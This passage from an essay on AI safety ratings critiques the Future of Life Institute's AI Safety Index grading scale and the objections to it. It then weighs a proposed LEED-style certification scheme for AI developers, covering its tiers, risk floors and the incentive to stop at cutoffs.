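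The scale is least informative at the bottom. An F covers every score below 0.7, a range about twice as wide as the other tiers, and six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety. If the differences between dangerous companies matter most, the bottom is a poor place for the widest tier. The numerical scores help, since they show that xAI's overall result was about twice Mistral's, but the institute publishes them only for the overall grades.

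EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a preliminary ranking of models, shows why a score is useful alongside a letter grade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81 and got an A, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 and got a B. The next 13 models, with scores from 76 to 66, also got a B. The scores show that Opus did almost as well as Sonnet and much better than some of the other models with a B, which readers couldn't tell from the letters alone.

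### Three objections to the index

A company with a low grade could object that the index measures openness more than safety. The three companies that got an F in summer 2026 were among the four that didn't return the survey, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. The survey partly addresses this by letting companies fill gaps in their disclosure. Companies that decline don't automatically get the lowest grade, and Alibaba, the fourth that didn't respond, got a D−. But a reader who sees an F still can't tell how much of it reflects what the company didn't disclose, as with Leapfrog's hospitals.

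Chinese companies could also object to their grades, because binding rules leave them less reason to publish voluntary policies. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, and the reviewers took it into account, though not always to the companies' advantage. They treated Z.ai's deference to government guidance on existential safety as "complete passivity".

A third possible criticism concerns the reviewers' own opinions. David Krueger, one of the seven, calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" on the index's web page. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest, and acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgments. A volunteer with strong views is still less worrying than a bond-rating agency that depends on the issuer's fee, because no reviewer gains by flattering a company.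 Any bias is more likely to lower the grades than to raise them.

Readers may also mistake the index for a judgment on products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Mistral's F is compatible with the "Good" rating that MLCommons gave the company's filtered 2024 models, because a company can sell a reasonably well-filtered chatbot without publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

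### A LEED for AI

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose a certificate that a developer could apply for and then show to customers, which neither of these schemes provides. Like Brundage and colleagues, they argue that the market doesn't reward careful developers because buyers can't identify them. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The team also compared ten existing schemes and standards. Only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gave buyers a strong signal, and none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

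The proposed tiers are modeled on LEED, a green-building rating that gives partial credit for energy, water, materials, indoor environment and site. A building can earn a certificate without a perfect score in any of these areas. For AI, the base tier would rely on evidence that many developers already produce, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence of good results in actual use, and an independent body would verify all of it. The proposal doesn't specify the number of tiers or the weight of each area.

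Letting high scores in some areas make up for a low score in another is riskier for AI than for buildings. Suppose a scheme awards up to 20 points in each of five areas, including protection against misuse, and sets its four tiers at 40, 50, 60 and 80 points. A system with no protection against misuse and 16 points in each other area would total 64 and reach the third tier, as would a system with 12 points in every area. Poor water use rarely makes a building's good insulation dangerous, but a very capable and well-documented AI system with no protection against misuse may be more dangerous than a mediocre one.

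Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise the need for a "risk floor" beneath the tiers but don't specify how it would work. A minimum of 8 points in every area would exclude the unprotected system. But each minimum adds a cutoff at which the certifier can make a mistake. A system that deserves to pass all five, and has a 90% chance of passing each, passes them all only 59% of the time. It would make sense to set minimums only for the areas where failure could be catastrophic and let scores in the other areas offset one another.

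Developers would probably also stop at the cutoffs, as refrigerator makers did with Energy Star. Partial credit could make this worse. A refrigerator maker had to improve efficiency to reach the cutoff, but a developer three points short of a cutoff could earn them in whichever area was cheapest. Publishing more documentation usually costs less than making a model harder to misuse, so a system just above a cutoff might have gained its last points without becoming safer. The certifier could reduce the temptation by publishing the points for each area beside the tier, or requiring some of the points for each higher tier to come from safety.

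Separating the tiers by evidence of benefit can also hide differences in safety. In the proposal's example, a system that excels on safety and transparency but has no long-term evidence from users gets the entry tier. A system that barely meets the safety requirements could get the same tier, so a buyer who mainly wants to avoid harm couldn't use the tier to tell them apart. Long-term evidence also takes time to collect, and developers often replace a model within months, so even very safe new models could stay in the entry tier until they were obsolete.

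Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond to the objection that developers lack the necessary evidence. They say that leading laboratories already have much of it and that the certifier would mainly standardise and check it. They also respond to the objection that AI needs laws instead, saying that a voluntary certificate can work while legislation catches up. They point to a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent bodies to verify AI systems against goals set by the state.

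They think the most practical objection is the third, that buyers may not care enough. In response, they propose building the certificate into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. SOC 2, a voluntary standard for how service companies protect customer data, became almost compulsory once large customers began to demand it. But a purchasing rule like that usually sets a single minimum tier. If most large customers asked for the second of four tiers, developers would have a strong reason to reach it and much less reason to go further, just as Medicare's bonus made four stars matter more than five.
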